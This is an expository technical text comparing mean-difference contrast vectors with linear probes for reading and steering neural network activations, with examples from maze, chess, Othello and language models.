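*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of contrast on a world state. It studied a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The network was a 15-layer convolutional network, not a transformer. It passes the same small filters over every part of an image, so its activations keep the maze's spatial layout. At the layer studied, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers in all. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

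Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at its starting point both times. The cheese vector is the difference between the activations from the two runs. The contrast is unusually clean because they could delete the cheese from the image without changing the walls. An Othello move list can't be edited this cleanly, since deleting one move can change who owns many discs and make later moves illegal.

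One test used 100 mazes and measured the network's moves at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely, and the network often behaved as though the cheese were absent. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the activations already represented the cheese. A second vector, for the top-right corner, drew the network towards the corner when added but had no effect when subtracted. Testing only addition or only subtraction would therefore have missed one of the two effects.

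Other evidence from the same network supports the idea that these activations encode the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues visually identified 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked it. They replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The most likely action where the paths split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

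### The chess skill vector

Karvonen used contrast to find a direction for player skill in a chess-playing transformer. He averaged the model's activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by high-rated players, did the same for 2,000 games by low-rated players, and subtracted the second average from the first. He does not give the rating limits for these groups, but they were presumably the same as for his skill probe. The directions for his board edits all come from linear probes, so his study compares the two methods on skill but not on board state.

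For that comparison, he made a second skill vector by subtracting the probe's low-skill weights from its high-skill weights. He scaled the probe vectors to a standard length, but got slightly better results when he left the contrastive vector at its natural length. Unlike a probe vector's length, this length is meaningful, because adding the whole vector at the layer where he measured it would move the average low-skill activation exactly onto the average high-skill one. In practice, he added about a tenth of it at each of several layers to make the model play better.

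Because the 4,000 games are not paired, any average difference between the strong and weak players' games goes into the vector along with skill. For example, the two groups may choose different openings and reach turn 25 with different numbers of pieces. The limits on turn number keep the groups at a similar stage of the game but don't control for these other differences. The differences may be harmless or even helpful for steering, since stronger play involves different positions. They would matter more to someone who wanted to read one fact about the board.

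### A contrast for one square

A simple way to build a contrast for E4 is to group positions by what the square holds. The researcher runs the model on a large set of games, averages the activations from positions where E4 holds a disc of the player to move, and subtracts the average from positions where it holds an opponent's disc. A similar contrast separates positions where E4 is empty from those where it is occupied. The same stored activations can be used for all 64 squares. However, the groups being compared also differ in ways other than what E4 holds.

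Move number is the most obvious of these confounds. A square stays occupied once someone plays on it, so the "occupied" group contains later positions on average, and the contrast includes the difference between late-game and early-game activations. Computing the difference between the groups separately at each move number and then averaging the results removes this confound.

Neighbouring discs are harder to deal with. One move can flip a whole line, and adjacent discs often belong to the same player. Positions with "mine" on E4 will therefore have "mine" on D4 and F4 more often than the other group, and the contrast will include some of the directions for those squares. Grouping positions by the contents of every neighbouring square would soon leave too few in each group.

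The alternative is to search for two legal games of equal length whose boards agree everywhere except on E4. Nanda and colleagues did something similar to study how the model knows that a square is empty. They collected 4,569 partial games that contain a given move, such as A4, and replaced that move with another that kept the game legal. They used these games to find which attention heads carry the information, not to build a steering direction. The paired boards also differ on other squares, because the substitute move fills a different square and may flip different discs.

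Researchers can also use different move orders as a control. The openings E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 lead to the same board with the same player to move. Any difference between their activations must reflect the order of moves, and suggests how much of a contrast could come from order alone. Averaging over several orders for each board reduces the effect of order. The method assumes that the model treats the two games alike, which may depend on its training. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on the Othello model trained on championship games. That model may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The model trained on random games did not have this fault.

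### Why black minus white cancels

The side to move can distort the result more than the other confounds. Suppose a researcher ignores whose turn it is and subtracts the average activation with a white disc on E4 from the average with a black one. On black's turns, this gives the mine/yours direction, because a black disc is "mine" and a white one is "yours". On white's turns, the roles are reversed, so the subtraction gives the same direction with a minus sign. If the researcher pools positions from both players' turns, the two differences nearly cancel. A linear probe trained on colour labels fails for the same reason.

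What does remain may mislead. In the notation of the previous section, let the activation be

$$x = r + a\tau u + b\,m\,d$$

where $\tau$ is +1 on black's turns and $m$ is +1 for "mine" (both are −1 otherwise), $u$ and $d$ are the corresponding directions, $a$ and $b$ are their strengths, and $r$ is the rest. Suppose each side has half the turns, and the disc on E4 belongs to the player who has just moved in 55% of positions, whichever colour that player has. When the disc is black, $m$ then averages 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. When it is white, $m$ also averages −0.1, so the mine/yours part cancels exactly. The side to move doesn't cancel, because $\tau$ averages −0.1 with a black disc and +0.1 with a white one.

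| Contrast on E4 | Difference in $m$ | Difference in $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mine minus yours | 2 | 0 |
| Black minus white | 0 | −0.2 |

If we ignore any difference in $r$, the "colour" vector in this example points along the direction for whose turn it is, so we would learn nothing about E4 by steering with it. In real games the percentages vary with the square and the colour, so the mine/yours part cancels only approximately. To avoid this, a researcher can sort by mine and yours or use only one player's turns.

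A contrastive method doesn't require training a classifier, but for a board square it needs the same labels as a probe, because sorting positions by the content of E4 requires knowing what E4 contains. In an example outside board games, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026) trained a small transformer on an arithmetic puzzle in which a program can determine after every step whether the target number is still within reach. They used the same labels for their linear probes and their mean differences.

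### Contrast without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does dispense with labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other false, but the researcher need not know which. To remove the effect of the answer word, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and treat the "No" group likewise. They then train a linear probe, whose output $p(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

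$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, penalizes assigning a probability of one half to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluate the method using whichever of the two assignments scores better.

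Over five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In one model, a prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. CCS is appealing because it might reveal what a model represents about questions that people cannot answer. It is much less useful for board positions, where a program supplies every label.

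The main objection is that many properties other than truth also satisfy the loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. If a question has the property, the probe can output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the reverse. Both terms of the loss are then zero.

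They also ran experiments, because the proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such rule or that training would find it. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and in many training runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. Both versions of a prompt contain the same word, so a direction for the word alone could not give them opposite answers. The activations must have contained the combination of word and answer. In a more realistic test, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

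Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS from 30 random starting points, and its accuracy on one dataset averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. On datasets where CCS normally did well, the confidence loss alone worked nearly as well as the full method, whereas the consistency loss alone reached only about 60% to 70%. They show that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. This fits an earlier observation, which Farquhar and colleagues credit to Emmons, that plain PCA on the pair differences is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The accuracy of CCS therefore appears to come mostly from the contrast pairs. Schouten and Bloem's version measures consistency relative to the variation along each direction. It has an exact solution, which removes the dependence on random starts, but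 it still needs pairs that isolate one property.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on data with a more prominent distracting property, data with very unequal numbers of true and false examples, and questions with no definite answer. No method worked reliably on any of the three.

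In Othello, for example, if a move does not flip the disc on E4, that disc still changes from "mine" to "yours" or back, because it is now the other player's turn. Consecutive positions therefore form contrast pairs for E4 without any labels, and subtracting separate averages for black's and white's turns would remove the information about whose turn it is. But the same positions also form contrast pairs for every other disc that the move did not flip. A probe trained on them could learn D4 instead of E4 and satisfy the consistency loss about as well, so a researcher would need labels to find out which square it had learned.

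## Why do the two methods give different directions?

A linear probe and a mean difference usually produce different vectors from the same activations and labels, and more data does not make the vectors converge. The mean difference is the average change in the activation when a fact changes. A probe's weights are trained to predict the fact, so they also depend on other variation in the activations that interferes with the prediction.

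### Two squares in two dimensions

The difference already appears with two squares and two dimensions. Let $a$ be +1 when one square holds "mine" and −1 when it holds "yours", and let $b$ do the same for another square. Suppose the model stores both facts in the activation

$$h = a\,u + b\,v, \qquad u = (1, 0), \quad v = (0.6, 0.8)$$

The directions $u$ and $v$ both have length 1, but they are not orthogonal, since $u \cdot v = 0.6$. The dot product $h \cdot u$ is therefore $a + 0.6b$, a mixture of the two facts. To read $a$ alone, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with $u$ and 0 with $v$, which is $w_a = (1, -0.75)$. The corresponding vector for $b$ is $w_b = (0, 1.25)$.

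| $a$ | $b$ | $h$ | $h \cdot u$ | $h \cdot w_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −1 |

The reader $w_a$ has a weight of −0.75 on the second coordinate, although $a$ has no effect on that coordinate. This weight cancels $b$'s contribution to the first coordinate.

If the four boards are equally common, the average activation is (1, 0) when $a$ is +1 and (−1, 0) when $a$ is −1. The mean difference is therefore $2u$, which points along the direction in which the model stores $a$, about 37 degrees away from the clean reader $w_a$. Reading $a$ with $u$ still gives the correct sign on all four boards, but only by a narrow margin when the squares differ. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate, $u$ would give the wrong sign 10.6% of the time,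 compared with 5.5% for $w_a$.

### The Fisher discriminant

The clean reader is not quite the best one in the presence of noise. To find the best, suppose that the activations in each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that the two clouds have different means, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$. This within-class covariance describes how widely the activations spread in each direction around their own class mean. The log-density of a cloud with mean $\mu$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu)$ plus a constant. When we subtract one log-density from the other, the terms quadratic in $h$ cancel, because the covariance is shared, and we get

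$$\log\frac{p(h \mid +)}{p(h \mid -)} = (\mu^+ - \mu^-)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} h + \text{constant}$$

The best classifier is therefore linear, with weights

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ is the mean difference. This is the Fisher discriminant, also called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). A probe trained by logistic regression models the log-odds as a linear function of the activation, so under these assumptions it approaches the same direction as the data grow. Even without Gaussian clouds, the Fisher discriminant still maximises the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes.

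Multiplying by $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ shrinks the weights along directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. If this variation is equal in every direction, the multiplication changes only the length of the mean difference, so the probe and the mean difference point in the same direction. The nearest-mean reader of the previous section implicitly assumes this equal spread. *The Geometry of Truth* multiplies its mean difference by the inverse covariance only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

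In the two-square example, with noise of variance 0.25 in each coordinate, the within-class covariance is $vv^\top + 0.25I$. The Fisher discriminant points along (1, −0.54) and has an error rate of 4.6%. It cancels less of $b$ than the clean reader does because a larger weight on the second coordinate would add more noise.

Noise also makes correlations useful to a probe. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.5, the value of $b$ is evidence about $a$, so the best direction moves to (1, −0.32), which responds to $b$ about a third as strongly as to $a$. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for either language or gender could also pick up the other.

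### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and then read the weights as a map of the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish between a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the channels removes the heartbeat, but the signal's pattern is (1, 0). Someone who read the filter as a map would wrongly conclude that the second channel also carried the signal.

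In these terms, $w_a$ is a filter and $u$ is a pattern. Haufe and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. For a single filter $w$, the pattern is

$$\frac{\Sigma_h w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot h)}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. The result is the covariance of each coordinate with the filter's output, divided by the variance of that output.

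Applying this to the Fisher discriminant gives back the mean difference. If a share $\pi$ of the examples belongs to the positive class, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the means, $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. Then

$$\Sigma_h w = \Sigma_W w + k\,\Delta\mu = (1 + k)\,\Delta\mu$$

Since $w$ is the Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma_W w$ equals $\Delta\mu$. Multiplying $w$ by the full covariance of the activations gives $(1+k)\,\Delta\mu$, where $k$ is the scalar $\pi(1-\pi)\,(w \cdot \Delta\mu)$, so the product points along $\Delta\mu$. The two methods therefore describe the same signal, the probe as a filter and the mean difference as a pattern. A researcher who has only a probe's weights and a set of unlabelled activations can estimate the direction of the mean difference by multiplying the weights by the covariance.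 The match is only approximate for probes trained with a penalty or a different loss.

The difference can be large. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor made up 60% of the recording and the signal 10%. They fitted three logistic regressions, two of them with penalties meant to keep the weights simple. The weights correlated with the signal's true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 after conversion. The unconverted weights also varied more between datasets, because they depend on the noise as well as the signal.

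### What happens when each direction is added

A researcher who wants to change $a$ from "yours" to "mine" has to add something to the activation. The clean readers $w_a$ and $w_b$ can measure what each candidate does to the two squares:

| Direction added | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reader, (1, −0.75) | +1.5625 | −0.9375 |
| Mean difference, facts uncorrelated, $u$ | +1 | 0 |
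| Mean difference, correlation 0.5, $u + 0.5v$ | +1 | +0.5 |

(The mean differences are shown at half their length.) The clean reader's output doesn't depend on $b$, because its vector $(1, -0.75)$ has a dot product of zero with $v$. But adding that vector to an activation lowers $b$, because the vector equals $1.5625u - 0.9375v$.

Adding the mean difference changes only $a$ when the facts are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, $b$ averages +0.5 when $a$ is +1 and −0.5 when $a$ is −1. The class averages then differ in both facts, so subtracting them gives $2u + v$. Adding this vector changes $b$ half as much as $a$.

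More generally, for two directions of length 1 with overlap $c = u \cdot v$, the clean reader is $(u - cv)/(1 - c^2)$. Raising $a$ by 1 with an edit along this reader lowers $b$ by $c$, while doing so along the mean difference raises $b$ by the correlation $\rho$. Probe edits therefore change other facts when the model stores them along directions that overlap with the target's, even if the facts are independent in the data, whereas mean-difference edits change other facts when they are correlated with the target in the data, even if the stored directions are perpendicular.

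Flipping $a$ from −1 to +1 changes it by 2, so the spillover can be large enough to change the second square. In the example, the probe edit lowers $b$ by 1.2, which flips the second square by turning a $b$ of +1 into −0.2. The mean difference from correlated data raises $b$ by 1, which turns a $b$ of −1 into 0 and leaves the second square undecided.

Othello is likely to produce both problems. The contents of neighbouring squares are correlated, as the previous section noted. It is harder to tell how much the stored directions overlap, and the angles between probe directions are a poor guide. In the example, $u$ and $v$ have a cosine of +0.6, but the clean readers $w_a$ and $w_b$ have a cosine of −0.6. Noise and correlation can then raise the cosine between trained probes.

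A researcher who has labels for the other squares can correct for correlation by using least squares to fit the activation as a weighted sum of all the labels, instead of comparing averages for one square at a time. In the example, this recovers $u$ and $v$ separately, even at a correlation of 0.5, because each label accounts for its own share of the change. The conversion of Haufe and colleagues does the same when applied to both readers at once, because it then divides by the covariance matrix of the two readouts, which removes their correlation. However, the fit has to include every fact that is correlated with the target, and the estimates become noisier as the correlations grow. Balanced contrasts deal with the same confounds through the choice of inputs.

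Contrast pairs show the same geometry. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two classes from the direction in which an activation must move to switch to the opposite value. In the example, a pair that differs only in $a$ consists of $u + bv$ and $-u + bv$. Their difference, $2u$, gives the second direction. Their sum, $2bv$, contains only what the two inputs share, so a good probe should output zero for it. The two directions agree if every other feature's direction is perpendicular to the target's.

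The analysis above measures an edit with clean readers, but a model's later layers may read $a$ along some other vector. The actual side effects would then differ from those in the table. The algebra suggests that steering should favour the mean difference when correlations are weak. Experiments on language models, such as those in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), test how far this holds.

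### Penalties and perfect separation

Two probes trained on the same data can also differ from each other. One reason is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting accidents of its training data. Sadeghi and Becker study the family

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

in which $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding $\lambda I$ has the same effect as adding noise of variance $\lambda$ to every coordinate. In the noise-free example with uncorrelated squares, the direction is close to (1, −0.75) for a tiny $\lambda$, (1, −0.54) for 0.25 and (1, −0.29) for 1. It approaches (1, 0), the mean difference, as $\lambda$ grows. Regularisation therefore turns a probe gradually into a mean difference.

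The effect of a penalty $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A $\lambda$ of 1 would make the direction almost a pure mean difference in the Llama model and have little effect in the Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express $\lambda$ as a multiple of this average variance.

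Logistic regression behaves similarly. If training starts from zero weights, with equal numbers of examples in the two classes, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps turn the weights away from that direction as the probe learns which variation to cancel. Stopping training early may therefore leave the probe's direction closer to the mean difference than training to the end would, even without a regularization penalty.

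When a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, as *The Geometry of Truth* notes, citing Soudry and colleagues. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) also notes that no finite set of weights is best in this case. Scaling up the weights of a separating probe always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing while their direction settles, unless a penalty stops the growth.

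The maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples nearest to the boundary, so the class averages and the covariance don't affect it directly. For the four boards in the table, it is (1, −0.75), regardless of how often each board occurs. But a single combination of facts missing from the training data can change the direction considerably. Without the board with $a = +1$ and $b = -1$, it would be (1, 0).

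Perfect separation is common in language-model research, where activations have thousands of dimensions and a dataset may contain only a few hundred examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate the classes, whatever the labels mean. The covariance matrix also has no inverse, because activations don't vary within the classes along some directions. Othello probes are less prone to these problems, since they have around 100,000 training samples in 512 dimensions and still make some errors.

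### Adding "mine" and adding "mine minus yours"

The probe's probabilities depend only on the differences between its three rows, so adding the same vector $q$ to all three leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore does not determine the "mine" row, which one might add to steer a square towards "mine".

The choice greatly affects steering. In the two-square example, a probe for $a$ could have the rows (0.5, −0.375) for "mine" and (−0.5, 0.375) for "yours". Adding $q = (0, 1)$ to both gives (0.5, 0.625) and (−0.5, 1.375), which make the same predictions. But adding the new "mine" row to an activation raises $a$ by only 0.03 and $b$ by 0.78, as measured by the clean readers. The difference between the rows is (1, −0.75) in both versions, because $q$ cancels.

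In practice, the offset comes from the starting weights and the penalty. A penalty on the squared weights makes the three rows add up to zero. Even then, the "mine" row is not a pure direction for ownership. Write $p$ for Nanda's mine-minus-yours direction and $e$ for his direction separating empty squares from occupied ones. When the rows add up to zero,

$$w_{\text{mine}} = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{3}e$$

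Adding this row pushes the square towards "mine" and away from "empty", which may help when placing a disc on an empty square. The direction $p$ is the more natural choice for flipping a disc that is already there, although it is still a reading direction, and adding it can also affect other squares.

The mean activation for "mine" isn't arbitrary in the way that a probe's row is, but it includes everything that all the activations have in common, so adding it would also shift the model's activations by that shared part. Subtracting the "yours" mean removes the shared part.

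### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose a way to convert reading directions into steering directions without relying on correlations in text. Their theory covers the last step of a language model, where the final activation $h$ meets one output vector $\gamma_y$ for each word $y$:

$$P(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot \gamma_y)$$

If the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction, $g$, as those for "man" and "woman", then $g$ can be used to read the concept "male to female", because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to $h \cdot g$. The steering direction $s$ is different. Adding it to $h$ should raise the probability of the female word without affecting other concepts, such as whether the word is capitalized. This requires $s$ to have a positive dot product with $g$ and a dot product of zero with the reading directions of the other concepts.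 The vectors $w_a$ and $u$ have the same relationship in the two-square example.

Training does not fix the angles between these vectors. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every activation by the inverse of its transpose, all the dot products $h \cdot \gamma_y$ stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the angle between two reading directions can change, so we have no reason to expect their ordinary dot product to carry any information about the concepts.

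Park and colleagues replace it with $\langle g, g' \rangle = g^\top M g'$, where the matrix $M$ is chosen so that the reading directions of "causally separable" concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. Given enough such concepts, they prove that $s = Mg$, up to length. They estimate $M$ as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors, counting every word in the vocabulary once.

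The two-square example shows how this works. Suppose the model has four output words, with vectors $\pm w_a \pm w_b$. The inverse of their covariance matrix is

$$M = uu^\top + vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying by it turns $w_a$ into $u$ and $w_b$ into $v$. When $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, $M$ is also the covariance of the activations, so the conversion of Haufe and colleagues gives the same answer. When they have a correlation of 0.5, converting $w_a$ with the activations' covariance gives a multiple of $u + 0.5v$, whereas $M$ still gives $u$, because the vocabulary has not changed.

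This advantage depends on assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, even if they are correlated in running text. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French should give little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The theory also needs as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, and it determines $M$ only up to one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 for convenience, without a principle for choosing them.

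"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Of 27 concepts, all but one ("thing to part") had roughly consistent reading directions. Adding the converted direction for "male to female" after the words "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" but left the odds of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. Separable concepts were also close to perpendicular under the new inner product.

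The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than the steering results. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where the theory predicts it should not. The likely reason, according to Lee and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis, is that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance (whitening) can make them so even without causal separability.

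Applying the method to a board model would be difficult. The proofs cover only the final activations, while researchers mostly read and edit the board in earlier layers. Othello-GPT also has only 60 output vectors in 512 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Each output represents a move, not the content of a square, so no two outputs differ only in who owns E4. A square's states do not fit the original theory either, since ownership is undefined when the square is empty. Park and colleagues later extended the framework to concepts with several values in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The extension represents each value as a vector and the whole concept as a polytope, so mine, yours and empty would be the corners of a triangle.

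## Which method reads better, and which edits better?

In most studies that score both methods on the same activations, the probe reads better than the mean difference. Studies that edit with both methods disagree about which edits better, partly because "probe" covers everything from a Fisher discriminant with almost no penalty to a heavily penalised logistic regression, and partly because researchers apply and score their edits differently. Few of these studies use board games, so most of the evidence comes from language models.

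### Reading

Sadeghi and Becker computed the family of directions $w_\lambda$, which runs from the discriminant to the mean difference, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma). For truthfulness they used questions followed by true or false answers, and for sentiment they used positive and negative reviews. They scored reading by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example has a larger dot product with the direction than a random negative one, so a useless direction scores 0.5. The directions that read best had $\lambda$ at about one to three times the average within-class variance and scored 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89.

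Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar gap on a different task. The developer's and user's instructions contradict each other (for example, one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose), and a method has to predict from the activations which instruction the model will follow. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes.

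| Reader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| No activations | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The last row comes from a classifier that sees only which conflict the prompt contains, how each instruction is phrased and which side gives which instruction. The mean difference does no better than this classifier in two of the models and barely better in the third. The prompts mix 41 kinds of conflict with many phrasings and topics, all of which spread the activations within each class, and the mean difference makes no correction for that spread. (The Llama figures come from the last token of the prompt. In the other two models the discriminant read best at tokens that the model had already generated, when the outcome may be partly visible.)

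According to Sadeghi and Becker, the earlier benchmark *AxBench* (2025) found no such gap, with probes and mean differences detecting concepts in text about equally well. *AxBench* scores every token of a text and keeps the highest score, whereas Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token. When they tried the highest-score rule, their AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept. However, they had fitted the directions at the last token, so this does not show how directions fitted to all tokens would do. The difference in texts may matter more than the scoring rule. *AxBench* has a language model answer an instruction once normally and once while working in a given concept. The two groups of answers differ mainly in the concept, which leaves less unrelated variation for a probe to cancel.

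### Raising and lowering chess skill

The skill vectors in Karvonen's chess models allow a direct comparison of how well the two methods edit. He had each model play 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. Some games began from the standard position and others after 20 random moves. Without steering, the models play badly after a random opening, and the 16-layer model's win rate drops from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that the model predicts weak moves there because the opening looks like weak play, and his skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding a skill vector should therefore restore an ability the model already has.

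| Win rate (%) | No steering | Contrastive vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising skill, random boards, 16 layers | 16.7 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Raising skill, random boards, 8 layers | 15.7 | 31.3 | 24.7 |
| Lowering skill, standard boards, 16 layers | 69.6 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Lowering skill, standard boards, 8 layers | 49.6 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

Karvonen's tables show the contrastive vector ahead only when the aim was to raise skill, although he writes that it was more successful in every skill test. When the aim was to make the model play worse, the probe vector produced the lower win rate in both models. If each win rate is based on 5,000 games, the one-point gap in the first row is about the size of its standard error, so the methods are tied there. The other three gaps are about four to seven standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in the games.

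Still, I would not read much into the two rows for lowering skill, because almost any disturbance makes a chess player worse.

Karvonen required steered models to make legal moves more than 98% of the time. This rules out the crudest damage, but a model can play legally and still play badly for reasons unrelated to the skill direction.

Karvonen also tuned each vector separately. In the 8-layer model, for example, he added the contrastive vector to layers 4 to 7 and the probe vector to layers 5 to 7, at different strengths. His search over settings was not exhaustive, so the comparison is between the best settings he found. On standard boards, the contrastive vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% and from 49.6% to 54.8%. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training games was already stronger than the model, which leaves little to gain from steering it toward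 higher skill.

### Holding side effects equal

A stronger push usually moves the target further and disturbs everything else more. Two vectors tuned to their best strengths may therefore differ only in how much damage their settings allow. Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing directions at a fixed side effect, measured on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

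Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions for the next token without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at the same small $K$. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

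The table shows each effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. Here $\tau$ is the average within-class variance, so the columns run from the region where probes read best towards the mean difference.

| Concept and model | $\lambda = \tau$ | $\lambda = 10\tau$ | $\lambda = 100\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
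| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness, the direction that reads best steers only a fifth to two thirds as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the direction that reads best steers nearly as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steer better than either.

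Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no steering effect. For sentiment, though, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference itself by 23% to 97% at every depth where the mean difference had an effect.

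Much of that advantage came from the choice of texts. In the main experiment, the directions for sentiment came from the first 120 words of a review, while steering acted on a shorter prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ now steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect. In all six combinations, the best steering directions still lay nearer the mean difference than the best reading directions did.

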